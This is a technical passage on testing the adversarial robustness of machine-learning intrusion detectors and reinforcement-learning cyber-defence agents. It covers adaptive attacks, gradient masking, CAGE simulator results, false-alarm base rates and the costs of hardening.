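A paper that reports "adaptive" attacks has not necessarily tested its detector against an attacker who knows the defence. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), correcting one line of code breaks a published defence called Sabre. Sabre's developers replied that they had used "adaptive" to mean picking the most suitable existing attack for each sample, and had left attacks designed against Sabre for future work. The CARE study of security detectors similarly used the term for mixtures of existing attacks.

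### The test, in order

The tester fixes the threat model before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to shrink the attacker's budget until the detector passes. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and the attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Fresh random noise for every flow meets both conditions, provided the attacker knows its distribution. A fixed random offset added to every output does not, because a few queries would reveal it.

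Next, the tester attacks the whole system, including any filter, vote or alarm. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence can spoil gradients, and each can occur in the defences covered so far. Rounding and hard votes leave no useful gradient. Random noise, or a random choice of detector, gives a different gradient every time. A long chain of computations, such as a diffusion filter with dozens of steps, can make the gradient vanish or explode. The attack has to allow for whichever of these applies. It also has to work on the unprotected detector, because if it fails there too, its failure against the defended one is not evidence that the defence works.

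The third step is to use several kinds of attack: gradient-based ones, ones that only query the detector, ones transferred from substitute detectors, and learned ones. BIM and PGD are both gradient-based, so they count as one kind. The attack used in training is not enough on its own, even if it was the strongest available at the time. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) show that a defence for game-playing agents called Visual Foresight could restore an agent's performance under earlier attacks but not under universal perturbations. Agents trained with a stability penalty like SA-PPO's became less effective at L∞ budgets of 0.05 and above, and in Pong universal perturbations destroyed their performance. Li and colleagues describe work by Korkmaz in which agents hardened with two such training methods, one of them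 RADIAL, remained vulnerable to changes in directions that did not depend on the agent's policy.

The results of different attacks should be combined flow by flow. Suppose five attacks each get 10% of malicious flows past a detector, and no two succeed on the same flow. The best single attack gives an FNR of 10%, but an attacker who tries all five on a leaked copy of the detector can get 50% of malicious flows through. Carlini and colleagues therefore count an example as a failure if any of the attacks succeeds on it. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* uses a milder standard. It runs PGD from five random starting points and reports the lowest of the five average success rates.

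For a network defence agent, taking the worst of several attempts can also overstate the attack's effect. Results vary by chance between episodes, so the worst of five attacked episodes would look bad even if the attack had no effect. The fair comparison is with the worst of five episodes without an attack.

The tester then raises the attack budget until the detector fails. With no limit on the change, the FNR has to reach 100% unless the detector labels everything malicious. If it levels off at 60%, the attack is too weak. This check requires dropping the limits that real traffic places on the attacker, because a good detector may keep working at any budget under those limits. The antivirus detector hardened with AutoRobust, for example, relied on evidence that the attacker could not replace.

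Finally, the tester repeats the training and the test with several random seeds and reports the spread of results. The path-finding study did this with three seeds for its best training method. Average success under attack was similar across the seeds, at 94.6%, 95.1% and 94.6%, but success in each agent's worst attack condition varied more, at 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%. With only three runs, the 95% confidence interval for mean worst-case success is about 63% to 92%. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims.

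### Signs of a misleading test

Most of the signs below come from Athalye and colleagues and from Carlini and colleagues. They rest on the principle that an attacker with more knowledge, freedom or time can do whatever a weaker one could, so if the stronger attacker succeeds less often in a test, that suggests the attack was poor.

| Sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| PGD succeeds less often than FGSM | The search gets stuck, or the attack software has a fault |
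| Query-based or transferred attacks beat direct gradient attacks | The detector's gradients are misleading |
| Random changes fool the detector where gradient attacks fail | The gradients are nearly useless |
| Success does not grow with ε | The search gets stuck, or the attack has the wrong goal |
| Success stays below 100% with no limit on the change | The attack is badly set up |
| Doubling the number of steps raises success | The attack stopped too early, so the reported FNR is too low |
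| Success jumps when the tester switches to a stronger attack | The detector learned to defeat only the weaker attack |
| An attacker who knows the defence does worse than one who doesn't | The adaptive attack is poorly designed |

An attack can appear to fail because of a simple flaw in its code. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found that the versions of PGD in the four most widely used Python libraries for adversarial attacks returned the last point of the search, even when an earlier point had fooled the classifier and the last one did not. A tester who relied on these versions would have recorded some successful attacks as failures.

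Sabre's developers also said that iterated attacks did worse than single-step ones because the attacks had altered even samples the classifier already got wrong, which could correct its mistakes. A security test should count a malicious flow as missed if it passes unmodified, because the attacker can leave it alone. The developers left out attacks without gradients on the grounds that these were outside their threat model. That is a weak reason, since an attacker with full access can run them too, and they help to show whether the gradients are misleading.

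The damage to RADIAL's A3C agent did not always grow with ε. Its RoadRunner score rose when the budget went from 3/255 to 5/255, possibly because the attack did not aim to lower the score. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) used a similar list of signs to identify image classifiers with misleading gradients. These included classifiers trained against single-step attacks with a large budget, which fits the warning about training on FGSM alone.

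Passing all these checks does not establish robustness. Carlini and colleagues say that there are probably completely ineffective defences that would pass every check on their list. Randomised defences need particular care because the noise that disrupts gradients also disrupts most query-based attacks, so a tester may see gradient-based and query-based attacks fail for the same reason.

### Fixed opponents in security research

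The review by McFadden and colleagues indicates how rarely published work on reinforcement learning for security meets these standards. Two reviewers checked each of 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 for 11 pitfalls. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8, including pitfalls that were only partly present. The average for fully present pitfalls was about three per paper, which is still a lot for papers selected partly for their influence.

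Six of the pitfalls bear directly on claims of robustness:

| Pitfall | Fully present | Partly present |
|---|---|---|
| No allowance for opponents or networks that change | 35% | 20% |
| No analysis of variation between training runs | 58% | 9% |
| No evidence that training had settled | 42% | 29% |
| No allowance for what the agent cannot observe | 30% | 30% |
| Unclear whether the gain comes from learning | 23% | 27% |
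| Oversimplified environment | 18% | 23% |

The most common problem behind the first row was how other actors in the environment behaved, such as an attacker who never changes strategy. An agent can score well by learning this attacker's habits without learning to defend a network.

McFadden and colleagues demonstrated this in MiniCAGE, which comes with two scripted attackers. B-line heads straight for the critical server, while Meander tries to take over the whole network on the way. The researchers trained defence agents against one attacker or a mixture of the two, then tested them against both. The best possible score is zero.

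| Trained against | Tested on B-line | Tested on Meander | Tested on a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Mixture | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The B-line specialist performs very well against the B-line attacker but not against Meander. McFadden and colleagues say that training on both attackers mitigates the problem, but the improvement is modest. On the mixed test, the agent trained this way scored only 1.2 points better than the B-line specialist, well within the uncertainty, and its worst result was no better than the Meander specialist's. Varying the turn order during training helped more, raising the score from −72.7 to −28.4 when the intruder moved first.

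King, Bowman and Huang got a more encouraging result in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025). Their agent, KEEP, represents the network as a graph. In CAGE 2, the simulator that MiniCAGE reimplements, KEEP did slightly better against Meander when trained against both Meander and B-line than when trained against Meander alone, apparently because the broader training produced a better general strategy. A competing agent, which tries to identify the attacker and then switches to a specialist policy, did very badly against a slower Meander because it mistook the attacker for B-line.

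Two scripts are still a narrow test because a learned opponent can look for weaknesses that neither script exploits. Some studies use only one script. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), for example, uses only B-line in its MiniCAGE experiments. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026), CAGE 2 defenders retrained against learned attackers with new abilities scored significantly better against those attackers and remained robust against the original scripts. As with ATLA, the harder test is to train a new attacker against the retrained defender.

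A test with a learned attacker should also include an attacker that chooses at random from the same options, to show how much the learning adds. When McFadden and colleagues reran AutoRobust's malware-editing task with an attacker that chose its edits at random, it was already strong. Much of a learned attacker's success may therefore come from the edits it is allowed to make.

### What a loss of 628% means

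The largest published test of learned opponents uses CAGE 4, a later simulator in which five agents jointly defend an enterprise network for 500 steps. In *TRIDENT*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained a separate attacker against each of four defenders, all trained with forms of PPO. They also trained ordinary PPO attackers for comparison. The table shows the defenders' average scores.

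| Defender | Scripted attacker | PPO attacker | TRIDENT attacker | Relative loss under TRIDENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, retrained | −202 | −311 | −2,084 | 930% |
| H-MARL, version 3 | −133 | −272 | −850 | 541% |
| H-MARL, version 4 | −941 | −315 | −2,242 | 138% |
| MARL | −171 | −262 | −1,717 | 903% |

The average relative loss is 628%. A positive score cannot fall by more than 100% without going below zero, but these scores are totals of penalties, and a penalty can grow without limit. The relative loss is

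(new penalty − old penalty) / old penalty

so a loss of 628% means that the penalty became 7.3 times as large.

This measure gives great weight to defenders that started with small penalties. Version 4 of H-MARL lost 1,301 points and version 3 lost 717, yet version 3's relative loss is almost four times as large. The four defenders' combined penalty rose from 1,447 to 6,892, a factor of 4.8. The size of the decline also depends on the choice of zero point. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) puts the score of a defender that does nothing at −6,593. On a scale where that score is 0% and a score of zero is 100%, KEEP fell from 97% to 68%, which is a serious decline but still far better than no defence.

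Percentage losses are easier to interpret in CyberWheel, another simulator, because the defender's baseline score is positive. TRIDENT's attacker cut that score from 4,575 to 36, a loss of 99%, and the ordinary PPO attacker did slightly more damage, reducing it to −66. In CAGE 4, PPO attackers were much weaker than TRIDENT's, and against version 4 of H-MARL the PPO attacker did less harm than the scripted one. Because a learned attacker can be weaker than a scripted one, a tester should keep the scripted attackers in the test and report the worst result.

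These opponents act on the network, and the resulting alerts reflect what happened there, with the simulator's usual gaps and false alarms. Because the opponents don't falsify the defenders' observations, a training method or certificate that covers small changes to an observation offers no guarantee against them. Masukawa and colleagues do not describe any of their defenders as hardened against observation attacks, so their results don't show whether such hardening would also happen to help against these opponents.

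### How far to trust a CAGE 4 score

Rice and colleagues reran the released versions of KEEP and H-MARL Expert in their audit of CAGE 4 and got averages of −191 and −131, close to the published −194 and −130. The published scores are therefore reproducible, but small differences between them mean little.

One reason is chance. The official evaluation script fixes the random seed for the simulated network but not for the agents' choices, which account for about 89% of the variation between KEEP's episodes. An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6 points. Two sets of runs with the same KEEP agent differed by as much as 15 points, while the top two entries on the official leaderboard are less than 5 points apart. Retraining adds more variation. When Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch with three seeds, after repairing faults in its training program, the final scores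 were −317, −219 and −190.

The simulator also deducts one point from the score for every order to restore a machine, even if it discards the order because the agent is still busy with its previous action. The reward tables in the simulator's documentation do not list this deduction. These deductions make up 41% of KEEP's penalty against the scripted attacker and account for 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and H-MARL, so most of H-MARL's apparent lead reflects how often each defender restores machines.

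How the actor chooses its actions matters even more. KEEP scored −187 when it sampled from its action probabilities and −552 when it always took the most probable action. A tester who switches off sampling to make results repeatable therefore tests a much worse defender.

None of this accounts for TRIDENT's results, because the defenders lost between 717 and 1,881 points, far more than chance or the spread between training runs would produce. There is some doubt about which KEEP agent Masukawa and colleagues tested. They say they retrained it with the official settings, but the copy in their repository records different ones, and Rice and colleagues could not tell whether that copy produced the published score.

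The audit covers five published sets of results, including TRIDENT's and the official leaderboard. None includes all the information needed to compare its scores with others. Rice and colleagues ask authors to state the exact agent and whether they retrained it, the seeds, what any reported spread measures, the scoring rule, the attacker, and whether action counts refer to orders given or actions carried out.

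Rice and colleagues also wrote a more damaging attacker by hand, without learning or search. It raised both defenders' penalties about sixfold, to 1,116 for KEEP and 843 for H-MARL. TRIDENT's trained attacker had raised H-MARL's penalty to almost the same level, 850. Against KEEP, the trained attacker did nearly twice as much damage as the handwritten one, though on a different copy of the agent. A team that cannot train an opponent can therefore still learn a good deal by changing the scripted one's behaviour.

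## Counting the cost in missed attacks, false alarms and computation

Hardening a detector should let fewer manipulated attacks through, but it may also add false alarms, miss more ordinary attacks and use more computing power. How much the extra false alarms matter depends mostly on how rare attacks are.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small site that logs 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Only 1 record in 50,000 is then malicious. If b is the malicious share, Bayes' theorem gives

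share of alarms that are real = b(1 − FNR) / [b(1 − FNR) + (1 − b) · FPR]

Even if the detector misses no attacks and has an FPR of 1 in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. With an FPR of 1 in 1,000, which would look good in a research paper, 98% are false. Missed attacks have much less effect. At the lower FPR, raising the FNR from 0 to 30% reduces the share of alarms that are real from 66% to 58%.

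Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

### When hardening pays

In this hypothetical example, a network carries 1,000,000 flows a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. Attackers have adapted some of the malicious flows to evade the detector.

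| | Unprotected | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| FNR, ordinary attacks | 5% | 7% |
| FNR, adapted attacks | 60% | 20% |
| False alarms per day | 4,995 | 14,985 |

Hardening adds 9,990 false alarms a day. If s is the share of malicious flows that attackers have adapted, the unprotected detector misses 50 + 550s flows a day and the hardened one misses 70 + 130s. The hardened detector misses fewer once s exceeds 20/420, or about 4.8%. In general, the break-even share is

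c / (c + g)

where c is the performance lost on ordinary attacks (here 2 percentage points) and g is the performance gained on adapted ones (40 points).

| Share adapted | Missed, unprotected | Missed, hardened | Extra attacks caught | Extra false alarms for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 70 | −20 | – |
| 10% | 105 | 83 | 22 | 454 |
| 50% | 325 | 135 | 190 | 53 |
| 100% | 600 | 200 | 400 | 25 |

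The defender rarely knows s, and it can rise once attackers learn which detector they face. Counting flows is also crude, because an intrusion may involve many flows and catching one may be enough to detect it, and because the attackers who adapt may do the most damage.

The table assumes that somebody investigates every alarm. At five minutes each, the additional 9,990 would take 833 hours a day. If the team can investigate only 1,000 alarms a day and picks them at random, it finds fewer malicious flows with the hardened detector, even though that detector catches more attacks. When half of the malicious flows are adapted, 11.9% of the unprotected detector's alarms are real, compared with 5.5% of the hardened detector's, so the team finds 119 malicious flows with the unprotected detector and 55 with the hardened one. If every attack were adapted, it would find 74 with the unprotected detector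 and 51 with the hardened one. Sorting alarms by score would help, although an adapted attack that only just crosses the threshold would be near the bottom of the list.

The break-even formula also applies to a network defence agent, with returns in place of miss rates. In the ATLA experiments, for example, the most robust HalfCheetah agent lost 960 points of clean score and gained 5,466 under attack. That trade-off raises the average return if attacks affect more than about 15% of episodes.

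### Rewards and thresholds

The reward determines how readily a detector raises an alarm. Suppose a correct label earns 0, a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs M. If a flow is malicious with probability p, raising the alarm costs 1 − p on average and staying silent costs pM. The best policy is therefore to raise the alarm when

p > 1 / (1 + M)

With M = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with M = 50 it is about 2%.

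The mix of training traffic also moves the threshold, often by more than the reward does. In the test set used for the universal perturbations, 38% of flows are malicious, compared with 0.1% in the invented network. A flow that is equally likely to be benign or malicious under the first mix has only a 0.16% chance of being malicious under the second, assuming that each class of traffic looks the same in both. An actor trained on the first mix with equal penalties would behave in the invented network as if a miss were 612 times as bad as a false alarm. A team that considers a miss 50 times as bad would have to penalise false alarms about 12 times as heavily as misses during training.

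Setting the threshold after training is easier. Training pushes an actor towards always choosing the better label, which makes its output a poor estimate of p, but the output can still rank flows from least to most suspicious. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) used this approach with four supervised flow detectors. It scored 20,000 benign flows that the detectors had not trained on and set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores, for a target FPR of 1%.

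The FPR stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the target on test flows drawn at random from the same recordings. It rose to between 1.4% and 1.6% for the three detectors tested on flows from later in the recordings. In the invented network, a drift from 1% to 1.6% would add about 6,000 false alarms a day, so the threshold needs regular adjustment. Very low targets also need far more benign traffic, because with 20,000 flows and a target of 0.01%, only two flows would lie above the threshold.

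A fair comparison gives both detectors the same FPR. In the invented example, the hardened detector flags three times as many benign flows, which alone may explain part of its advantage. Lowering the unprotected detector's threshold until its FPR also reached 1.5% would catch some of the adapted attacks without any hardening.

Suppose the team instead raises the hardened detector's threshold to bring its FPR back to 0.5%, which increases its FNR to 10% on ordinary attacks and 30% on adapted ones. The hardened detector then misses fewer attacks than the unprotected one only if more than 14% of attacks are adapted, but it adds no false alarms. If half of the attacks are adapted, the team finds 138 malicious flows in every 1,000 alarms it investigates, compared with 119 using the unprotected detector. The hardened model is therefore worth having at this threshold, even though it is harmful at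 the lower one.

The AUC can't replace this comparison, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones no team could use. When Zaro left port scans out of the training data, the XGBoost detector had an AUC of 0.95 on port scans but caught only 10% of them at an FPR of 1%.

### Must robustness cost accuracy?

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into natural error, on clean inputs, and boundary error, on inputs that the model gets right but an attacker can push across its decision boundary. In the invented example, hardening raises the natural part of the FNR from 5% to 7% and cuts the boundary part from 55% to 13%. The paper's training method, TRADES, lets the designer trade one part against the other. Researchers disagree about whether hardening has to raise the natural error. If it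 always does, the defender can only choose how much accuracy on clean traffic to give up.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which the two conflict. Translated to network traffic, one feature is hard to fake and indicates the right label for 95% of flows. Each of d other features is only weakly informative, being normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean η for malicious flows and −η for benign ones. With η = 3/√d, averaging these weak features gives the right label more than 99% of the time.

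An attacker who lowers every weak feature by 2η makes a malicious flow look like one of the rare benign flows whose hard-to-fake feature is wrong. A detector that is 99% accurate on clean traffic has to label most of those rare flows benign, so it does the same with the disguised attacks. By the theorem, any detector with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has an accuracy under attack of at most 19δ, regardless of how much data it was trained on or how complex the model is. At 99% clean accuracy the limit is 19%, and at 96% it is 76%. A detector that uses only the hard-to-fake feature is 95% accurate both on clean traffic and under attack.

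How far this applies to network traffic depends on how many features the attacker can shift. With 75 weak features, the attack has to shift each one by about 0.7 standard deviations. If the attacker can shift only 13 of them by that amount, the simple average still labels 97.5% of flows correctly.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent. In four image datasets, they measured the distance between each image and the nearest one from another class. Apart from a handful of duplicates and noisy examples, even the closest pairs were at least three times as far apart as the usual attack budget. If the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class labels every clean input correctly, and still does so after any change of size up to r. This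 argument does not apply to Tsipras and colleagues' example, because its two classes overlap.

Yang and colleagues blame training methods for the accuracy that robust models lose in practice. The robust networks they examined did much better on training images than on new ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed that gap for two of the methods and improved accuracy with and without attacks.

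A defender could run the same distance check on traffic. When Zaro cleaned the CIC-IDS2017 dataset, he found that only 28 of about 2.1 million flows had exactly the same features as a flow with a different label. Near matches may not be as rare, and an attacker has a strong incentive to create more of them.

Recent theory has not settled whether robustness must reduce clean accuracy. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove that a sufficiently flexible robust classifier keeps its decision boundary close to the best one for clean data. The distance is at most a constant times ε if the best boundary is smooth, and a constant times √ε if it has corners. They describe Tsipras and colleagues' theorem as a result about linear classifiers, but it covers any classifier. Their own guarantee for finite datasets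 requires something like 10¹¹⁴ flows or more with 76 features and ε = 0.1. In contrast, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, a 2026 paper, proves that adversarial training in its setting loses some clean accuracy even with unlimited data, except in one special case.

Better training can reduce the loss of clean accuracy, even if it can't eliminate it. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found that using weaker attacks on training images near the decision boundary improved clean accuracy and hardly affected robustness. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists extra unlabelled data among the known ways to ease the trade-off, and most organisations have plenty of unlabelled traffic. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can even raise clean accuracy when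 there is very little training data. This benefit was clearest with handwritten digits and disappeared as they added data.

For flow detectors, an unavoidable loss seems more likely the more the useful information lies in features the attacker controls, such as packet counts and timings.

### What security data show

False positive rates (FPRs) before and after hardening are hard to find for intrusion detectors. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reports precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of malicious cases caught) on unmanipulated data for five types of supervised neural network, with and without adversarial training. The FPR can be calculated from precision, recall and the proportion of malicious cases in the data. One of the paper's datasets contains equal numbers of phishing and legitimate web addresses. The last column gives the share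 of phishing addresses caught under an attack that respects the relations between features.

| Network | FPR, before → after | Clean FNR, before → after | Caught under attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIME | 7.1% → 8.5% | 7.3% → 6.6% | 50% → 70% |
| TabTransformer | 5.7% → 7.9% | 6.3% → 5.9% | 9% → 57% |
| RLN | 5.5% → 8.6% | 5.4% → 4.7% | 11% → 56% |
| STG | 9.5% → 21.8% | 6.6% → 5.7% | 58% → 90% |
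| TabNet | 4.5% → 59.4% | 6.3% → 0.6% | 11% → 92% |

The false positive rate rose in all five models. After hardening, TabNet and STG caught the most attacks but also flagged by far the most legitimate addresses. The benchmark's main results don't show this, because the clean accuracy listed there closely follows the share of phishing addresses caught. By that measure TabNet improved from 93.4% to 99.5%, while its accuracy on phishing and legitimate addresses together fell from 94.6% to 70.0%.

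Some of the increase in false alarms may be due only to where the threshold was set. TabNet's AUC fell from 0.986 to 0.947, so it could still rank phishing addresses above most legitimate ones. A higher threshold would remove many of the false alarms but also some of the robustness. Simonetto and colleagues did not compare the networks at equal FPR, so the actual trade-off between robustness and false alarms is unknown.

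Their results for botnet traffic, where fewer than 1% of the examples are malicious, were much better. Adversarial training raised the share of attacks that VIME caught from 41% to 94%, with no change in its precision or recall on clean data. RLN's false positive rate roughly halved, from about 0.16% to 0.08%. TabNet, however, became useless because it labelled almost everything benign. Because the effects differ so much between networks, a defender has to measure them for each model.

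Dyrmishi and colleagues measured the clean AUC of detectors for three botnet families. Training on feasible attacks lowered it from 97.5% to 96.6% for Neris, from 63.5% to 59.6% for Rbot and from 80.0% to 71.9% for Virut. Training on unconstrained PGD examples protected the detectors just as well and lowered clean AUC by at most 1.2 percentage points. This version of PGD stopped changing a flow as soon as the flow fooled the detector, which probably kept clean AUC high. The Rbot detector was not far above guessing even before hardening, so robustness to evasion was not the most urgent thing to improve.

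Other studies give only part of the comparison. *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training*, a 2025 study of traffic from connected devices, reports 95.3% accuracy on clean data and 94.5% under FGSM. Its hardened detector wrongly flagged about 2% of 1,080,385 benign flows, or some 20,000, but the study does not give the false-alarm rate before hardening. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) warns that large perturbations in training bring no advantage and may harm clean performance. This is another reason to base the perturbation budget for training on the threat model without adding a generous margin.

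Switching to a different model may lead to fewer errors and less computation than any hardening. In Zaro's tests, ordinary random forest and XGBoost detectors still caught 99.7% of malicious flows at the 1% false positive rate when the attacker could change 42 of 82 features by up to 0.2 on a standardised scale. An exact search on a sample of flows confirmed that almost none could evade the detectors within those limits. The detectors may rely on features that the attacker couldn't change, although Zaro did not verify this. Tree-based detectors did very badly in the CARE study, so the result may not carry over to other data or threat models.

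Robustness to altered versions of known attacks should not count as protection against new ones. One of Zaro's neural networks caught 94.6% of known attacks under the strongest perturbation up to a budget of 0.2, but an average of only 22.8% of flows from attack families missing from its training data. Sommer and Paxson explained much earlier why machine learning struggles to find novel attacks in network traffic. In the invented example, new kinds of attack would form a third group, and nothing suggests that hardening would lower that group's FNR.

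### Computation

Each PGD step runs the network forwards to find the loss and backwards to find the gradient, which is about as much work as one ordinary training update. If the program attacks a share λ of the training samples with K steps each, training takes roughly

1 + λK

times as long. Ten steps on half of the samples make it six times as long, and ten steps on every sample eleven times. Random restarts multiply the attack's share again, and so does training several detectors to measure the spread between runs.

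This much computation is usually practical for a flow detector because the networks are small. Zaro's main experiment, with four types of detector, five random seeds and all the attacks, took 76 minutes on one modest graphics card. Eleven times that is about 14 hours. For a network defence agent, as for the simulated robots, running the simulator may take longer than computing the attacks.

Once the detector is in service, adversarial training adds no computation per decision, but smoothing, ensembles and filters do. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a graphics card can run the detector 100,000 times a second. The monitored network carries 1,000,000 flows a day, an average of 11.6 a second, with peaks of ten times that (116). The table assumes that each step of the diffusion filter takes as much computation as one run of the detector, which favours the filter, and that smoothing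 uses 20 extra copies to choose the label.

| Defence | Network runs per flow | Flows per second |
|---|---|---|
| One detector, with or without adversarial training | 1 | 100,000 |
| Vote of five detectors | 5 | 20,000 |
| Diffusion filter with 46 steps | 47 | 2,100 |
| Smoothing with 200 votes | 220 | 450 |
| Smoothing with 1,000 votes | 1,020 | 98 |
| Five detectors, each smoothed with 1,000 votes | 5,100 | 20 |
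| Smoothing with 1,000 filtered copies | 47,940 | 2 |

Smoothing with 1,000 votes keeps up with average traffic but falls behind at the busiest moments. Using 200 votes keeps up even then, but lowers the largest possible certified radius by about a quarter. Smoothing only the flows labelled "benign", where attackers hide, would save almost no computation because they make up more than 98% of all flows. Adding a second graphics card would be simpler, and would cost far less than the 833 hours a day spent checking false alarms in the earlier example.

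Certificates from interval or linear bounds don't slow the detector down, because the defender computes them in advance on test traffic. Policy smoothing also takes little computation in service, but it takes more beforehand, when the defender estimates the success rate. Estimating it from 10,000 episodes of 100 steps takes a million runs of the network, or ten seconds on the card in this example, plus the simulator's running time.
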